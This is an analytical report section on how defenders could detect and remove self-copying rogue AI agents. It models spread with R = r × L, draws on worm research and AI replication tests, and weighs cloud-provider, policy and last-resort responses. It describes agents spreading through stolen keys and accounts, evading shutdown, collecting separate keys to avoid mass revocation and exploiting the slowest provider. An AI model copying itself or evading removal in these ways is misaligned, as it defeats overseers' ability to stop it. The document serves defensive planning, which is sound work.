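### Who can cut an agent off

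The company that hosts a light copy's model receives the agent's instructions and the results of its actions with each request. If the company recognizes the agent, it can cancel the key, which immediately stops every copy using that key, whichever cloud it runs in. The company can also search its records for other keys used in the same way.

A model host's ability to cut off stolen keys is a strong control, but it works slowly if nobody is looking for misuse. Thieves ran up the $1 million bills on services whose hosts could have cut them off at any time. An agent might also have several stolen keys, or keys to several companies' models. The resale services, which Google calls "LLM Mixers," already combine keys this way, so their customers may not notice when one key stops working. To stop a light copy for good, every company whose keys it holds would have to refuse it.

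An agent with open weights doesn't need any of these companies. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026), OpenAI is likely to detect and ban a human hacker who misuses ChatGPT, but nobody can ban one who has downloaded the open-source model GLM-5.2 and runs it privately. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that such a hacker can work "with zero visibility to any provider or defender."

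Lanham's claim is true of the model's developer but too strong for everyone else. If the model runs on a stolen cloud account, the victims can still see the attack, because the cloud provider has a log of the order for the GPU machine and the account's owner gets the bill. Either can switch the machine off. But they don't have a record of the model's reasoning or a single switch that works on every copy, so they would have to find the copies one machine at a time.

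### Does growth give an agent away?

In 2024, researchers and others on an online forum debated whether people could find and remove self-copying AI agents. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an agent able to support itself and avoid shutdown would be practically impossible to eradicate. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, as Segerie supposed, an agent that steadily earned more than that could pay for another copy, which could do the same, until something limited their number.

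Segerie thought that even shutting down every machine at AWS and its competitors would not stop the agent for good. Somebody could restart the model from a saved file, or a copy could lie dormant on a private computer, and one surviving copy would be enough to spread again. Segerie was less certain about early agents that adapt poorly, and thought people might stop those if they caused enough disruption.

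In the main reply to Segerie's post, a commenter argued that growth would make the agents easier to notice. They would have to operate at the edges of society while people kept trying to find them and shut them down. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police and everyone they did business with. The commenter thought a superintelligent system could manage this but one of roughly human ability would struggle. In a later comment, someone on the same side accepted that it is hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money but thought it relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

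Others doubted that last step. GPUs are spread worldwide, many sellers ask few questions, and one participant reported recently renting three machines with eight H100s each without any identity check. Agents could also get people or companies to buy hardware for them. One of the doubters thought the world could keep rogue agents away from most of the GPU supply, and did not expect them to get even 5% of it, but thought agents working in many small, separate groups might be very hard to remove completely, as insurgencies and hacker networks have been.

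Past cryptomining cases give some support to both answers. Large bills attract attention, although Charles Parks deflected questions from both of his cloud providers for months. An agent that paid on time wouldn't build up the debts they asked him about. A large operation is also harder to notice when it is spread over many accounts, as PurpleUrchin's was.

Another reply cast doubt on whether an agent could earn enough to support itself. Companies can run the same kinds of agent legally, and competition between them should push the price of AI services down toward the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent selling the same services would then earn barely enough to rent its computing power, with nothing left for new copies. If this is right, honest work would support few rogue agents, and growth would require crime. An agent that stole its computing power would avoid this problem, as cryptojackers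 do, but its victims might notice it.

Some participants also questioned whether people would hunt the agents down. One estimated a roughly 60% chance that people would respond very cautiously and shut down all autonomous AIs. As long as the agents did little harm, governments might have more urgent priorities, much as police rarely pursue a cryptojacker who costs each victim a few dollars.

By this point the two sides were fairly close on scale and disagreed more about whether a small remaining population would matter. The skeptics thought it would fall far behind the AI companies, which have vastly more computing power, and that AI systems people had deliberately put in sensitive positions were a greater danger. Their opponents worried that if governments wanted to slow AI development, rogue agents could keep improving themselves in hiding, without the offices and employees that make companies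 easy to find. One commenter guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The skeptics answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict the agents' computing power, which would limit how fast they could improve even if some copies were never found.

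## How fast would removal have to be to stop copies from multiplying?

Defenders would have to remove the average copy before it had made one more. At the speeds measured in two copying tests from 2026, they would have between 54 minutes and 2.3 days. Nobody was trying to stop the agents in those tests, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. The limit applies to the mean survival time, so a small share of copies that nobody finds can keep the population growing.

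### The condition for dying out

The reasoning is the same as for an infectious disease. Suppose each copy makes *r* new copies a day and survives for *L* days on average. Over its life, it leaves

*R* = *r* × *L*

new copies. If *R* is 2, ten copies leave 20, which leave 40. If *R* is 0.5, ten copies leave five, which leave two or three, and soon there are none. Spread dies out when *R* is below 1, which means that *L* has to be less than 1/*r*.

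Defenders can lower *R* by detecting copies sooner or responding faster, which shortens *L*. They can also lower it by making copying slower or less likely to succeed, which lowers *r*.

Some copying still happens when *R* is below 1. A single starting copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, including itself. That is two copies when *R* is 0.5 and 100 when *R* is 0.99, so defenders who keep *R* only just below 1 could still have many copies to remove.

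### What research on earlier worms found

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react to Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. In their model, each infected machine tries ten random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, roughly one try in 12,000 succeeds, so each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes.

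The researchers compared two defenses. In one, all other machines stopped accepting traffic from an infected machine a fixed time after its infection. Delays under 20 minutes contained the worm, as the formula predicts, because a blocked machine can no longer infect anything. With longer delays, the worm kept spreading.

The other defense blocked the worm's content. Defenders identified a pattern in its traffic, called a signature, and every machine rejected traffic that matched it. This gave them two hours, six times as long as the first defense. One signature works against every copy, so defenders had a single deadline, counted from the first infection, instead of a new one for each infected machine.

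Moore and colleagues counted a defense as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95% certainty. They didn't use the average outcome because chance events early on can make a worm spread much faster. After four hours with no defense, their simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in one run in 20 it had infected at least 80%.

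### The same sum with AI agents

| Assumed speed | New copies per copy per day (*r*) | Average survival must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, average over seven days | 0.44 | 2.3 days |
| Toronto worm, first five days | 0.57 | 1.7 days |
| Palisade's chain, if a third of attempts succeed | 8.9 | 2.7 hours |
| Palisade's chain, if every attempt succeeds | 26.8 | 54 minutes |
| Code-Red, as simulated | 72 | 20 minutes |

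The Toronto worm went from one copy to an average of about 21.4 in seven days, counting the original. If the number had grown by the same percentage each day, *r* would be ln(21.4)/7, or about 0.44 per day.

But the growth was closer to linear at first, and Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, an average of 3.3 new copies a day. If the first copy also spread at that rate, defenders would have had only about seven hours to remove it. The 2.3-day limit is therefore probably too long for the start of an outbreak, when there are few copies to find. The worm was slow because each target took hundreds of queries to its language model, and the researchers expect faster hardware and more efficient models to leave defenders less time.

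Palisade's agent made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. The same model had a 33% success rate in separate runs, and at that rate a new copy would take three times as long on average. This assumes that failures take as long as successes and that an agent goes on to another target after its first success. Palisade measured neither, and the 54-minute figure comes from a single run.

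Hugging Face took about two and a half days to contain OpenAI's agents. If those agents had been copying themselves at the Toronto worm's average pace, *R* would have been about 1.1, just above the limit. At the slower of Palisade's two paces, it would have been 22. AWS restricts leaked keys within two minutes, which would be fast enough for every row of the table, but the restriction doesn't stop machines that are already running.

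Real values of *r* could be lower, because the tests used easy targets, or higher, because newer models are better at hacking.

### Why the slowest removals matter most

Suppose that defenders remove 90% of copies within an hour and the other 10% last for 30 days. The median survival time is an hour, which sounds excellent. The mean is

0.9 × (1/24) + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 3.04 days,

and at the Toronto worm's average pace *R* is about 1.3, so the copies multiply. Each neglected copy makes about 13 others in its 30 days. Defenders quickly remove about 12 of them, but on average slightly more than one ends up somewhere equally neglected and carries on.

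Removing the 90% even faster would hardly help. If defenders deleted them instantly, the mean would still be three days. Cutting the neglected share from 10% to 5% would bring *R* down to about 0.7, which would help far more than any improvement in the usual response time. Cloud providers' fastest responses are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could keep spreading, since that depends mostly on the accounts whose owners ignore their alerts and bills.

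Even with *R* at 1.3, a single starting copy in this example would have about a 95% chance of dying out, because it would probably be one of those that defenders remove within an hour. If someone launched 20 copies in unrelated places, there would be a roughly 60% chance that at least one of them started a line that kept growing. A few failed outbreaks would therefore be weak evidence that defenses were good enough to stop copies from multiplying.

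### Removing many copies at once

The formula treats each removal as a separate event, which is too pessimistic when copies depend on the same key or account. Cancelling one stolen key might stop 500 light copies, and suspending one stolen account might stop 20 heavy ones. As with the worm signature, the defender needs only one detection, however high *R* was.

Agents could avoid this weakness by collecting separate keys. Signatures have a similar limit, because Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that kept changing its form could need a different signature for every infected machine. Blocking its content would then work no better than blocking machines one at a time. The Toronto worm already creates a separate attack for each target, so a signature for one attack would miss others. It did leave other consistent traces, such as trying the same stolen logins on many machines, but Guan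 and colleagues warn that a criminal's version might hide them.

The GPU machines that copies share may be a better target than the copies themselves. The Toronto worm's light copies rely on a model running on these machines and can switch to another if one fails, so shutting the machines down one at a time would achieve little. The light copies would lose the model if all the machines were shut down together and the worm had no GPUs elsewhere.

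A sweep that misses a few copies only delays regrowth. If defenders removed 990 of 1,000 copies in a day but changed nothing else, the remaining ten would be back to 1,000 in about ten and a half days at 0.44 new copies per copy per day. At the slower of Palisade's rates, it would take about 12 hours.

If defenders keep *R* below 1, the population of copies will shrink even if they miss some on any given day, but they would have to keep up the effort until the last copy was gone. Air and colleagues write that "every copy must be disabled" because an agent that spreads by itself can't be contained at a single point. That condition is stricter than necessary to stop growth.

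### When targets run out

No outbreak can grow forever, because copies use up the suitable machines and accounts. If a share *s* of these targets is still free, each copy produces about *R* × *s* new copies. With *R* at 1.3, growth stops once copies occupy about 23% of the targets.

If defenders fix the weakness on each machine, the supply of targets shrinks and the outbreak ends. If they only delete the copy, the machine becomes a target again, and in the simplest model about 23% of the targets stay occupied indefinitely. People are often slow to fix the weakness. Moore and colleagues note that most machines infected by Code-Red took 16 days to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

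Copies of a large model should run out of targets sooner than copies of a small one, since few stolen accounts have a large enough GPU quota. However, newly leaked keys keep adding accounts. Nobody has published a count of stolen accounts that could run a large model, so it is hard to say where growth would stop.

### The slowest provider

Each provider can remove copies only from its own cloud, so one slow provider can be enough to keep copies multiplying. Suppose that new copies are spread equally across three clouds, and that two providers remove them within an hour while the third takes ten days. The mean survival time is then 3.4 days, and *R* at the Toronto pace is about 1.5. If the agent learned to use only the third cloud, *R* would be 4.4.

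Moore and colleagues found something similar when they let only some networks block the worm's content. When the 100 largest internet providers took part, filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still spread over the remaining routes and infected 18% of the vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted.

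The results also depended heavily on which networks installed filters. Filters at the edges of more than 5,000 randomly chosen customer networks limited infections much less than filters at the 100 largest providers, which carry other networks' traffic. Against a worm as fast as Code-Red, filters at the 40 largest were enough to keep infections below 5%. The comparison is less encouraging for clouds, because a large internet provider can block traffic between two other networks, but AWS can't remove a copy from a smaller company's servers.

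### Faster automatic removal

Besides restricting leaked keys, providers could automatically stop the machines that a suspicious key has started. If this stopped a share *c* of copies before they could make others and left the rest unaffected, *R* would fall to (1 − *c*)*R*. To bring that below 1, *c* would have to be more than 1 − 1/*R*. If the copies that escaped lasted 14 days on average, automatic removal would have to stop 84% of copies at the Toronto pace, or more than 99% at Palisade's slower pace.

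The objection to automatic removal is that software would also act on false alarms, and a faster response leaves less time to check them. Moore and colleagues make this point about blocking machines by address, where a false alarm cuts off an uninfected machine, and Railway's outage shows the same risk in the cloud. As a compromise, software could block new machines and new credentials immediately, while a person decides whether to delete what is already running. That would lower *r* with little disruption to the customer's existing work, but copies already running could still spread by breaking into other machines.

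Automation also can't shorten the time before anything looks wrong. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that labs tightened containment after the incidents of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, most of *L* may be detection time, and a faster response would help only a little.

### Warnings between companies

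Providers could tell each other when they find a copy. Suppose three clouds each hold one copy, and each provider finds its own at random, after six days on average. The first discovery would then come after two days on average. If that provider's warning let the others find their copies immediately, *L* would fall from six days to two, and *R* at the Toronto pace would fall from 2.6 to 0.9, even if no provider got better at finding copies on its own.

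Real warnings would achieve less. The copies would need to share something recognizable, and each recipient would need someone ready to act at once. A false warning could get an innocent customer shut out of several clouds on the same day. Providers may also be reluctant to share customer information with competitors, and privacy law may limit what they can disclose.

Governments could set rules for such exchanges in advance. In a 2025 report from the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, people have to argue about whether to act while the copies spread, as OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a test in June 2026. The researchers recommend agreed escalation procedures with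 regular exercises, better information sharing, and tracking of computing resources. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Finding out who is responsible could delay removal further. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They said that properly attributing the attack was a key need for shaping the international response. A government would probably need to know who launched an agent before asking another country to shut down a data center, though a cloud provider can delete the agent's copies without knowing this.

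### Making new copies harder to start

Some measures would lower *r* instead of *L*. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections and checking every request for access, so that a copy on one machine can reach few others. Their test network was the worst case, since every machine could reach every other. Adding these controls to an old network would be expensive for many companies and can break software that relies on open connections.

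Identity checks on cloud customers would make it harder for an agent to open its own accounts. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. The proposal would also have allowed restrictions on access for foreign customers involved in malicious online activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the checks as applying to foreign customers and lists the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

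In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. It is an export control, so an agent in an account stolen from an American company would be outside its purpose.

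The 2024 proposal would have burdened providers. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, describes significant civil and criminal penalties. Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign customers that could help train large AI models for malicious use. Honest customers would have had to give more personal information, and small providers would have struggled most with the paperwork.

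The checks would also fail to stop an agent that used stolen accounts or broke into individual machines, and a person could open accounts on an agent's behalf. If half of an agent's new copies depended on freshly opened accounts and the checks blocked every one, *r* would halve and the limit on *L* at the Toronto pace would double to 4.6 days. That would help considerably against an operation like PurpleUrchin.

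*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a role for cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. Besides checking customers' identities, they would keep records, classify the kind of work each customer is running and measure how much computing power each uses. These additional measures could help catch a stolen account whose use had changed. But the paper focuses on frontier AI, the most advanced models, whose developers use enormous amounts of computing power. A system designed to detect use on that scale could easily miss a heavy copy running on one or two GPUs.

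### Options of last resort

If copies had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the ground could shorten *L* by destroying machines over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might protect the computers inside, while the power grid could suffer enormous damage. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

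**Shutting down the internet** would lower *r*, because copies could no longer reach new machines. It would also disrupt banking, public safety and much else. The internet has no central switch, and its many alternative routes would make a complete shutdown close to impossible. One method would be to turn off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them are based in the United States. But other computers keep saved copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI agent could also use the numerical addresses directly.

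Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the agent without removing it. Existing copies would keep running, and defenders would have to find them without using the internet themselves. Any copies left when the network came back could start spreading again at the old rate.

Governments could release AI programs that spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares these "digital vermin" to a self-copying cryptojacking program that does useless calculations instead of mining. A "hunter/killer" AI could instead find and delete the rogue copies, which would shorten *L* directly. It could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But either kind of program might get out of control, and strict limits on its behavior might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

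Vermeer considers AI programs highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and anything that needs lengthy negotiation with other countries. Vermeer expects local measures to be better than electromagnetic pulses when authorities know which machines to target. Countries that had planned together before a crisis could take such measures in many places at once, with much less damage than a global shutdown.
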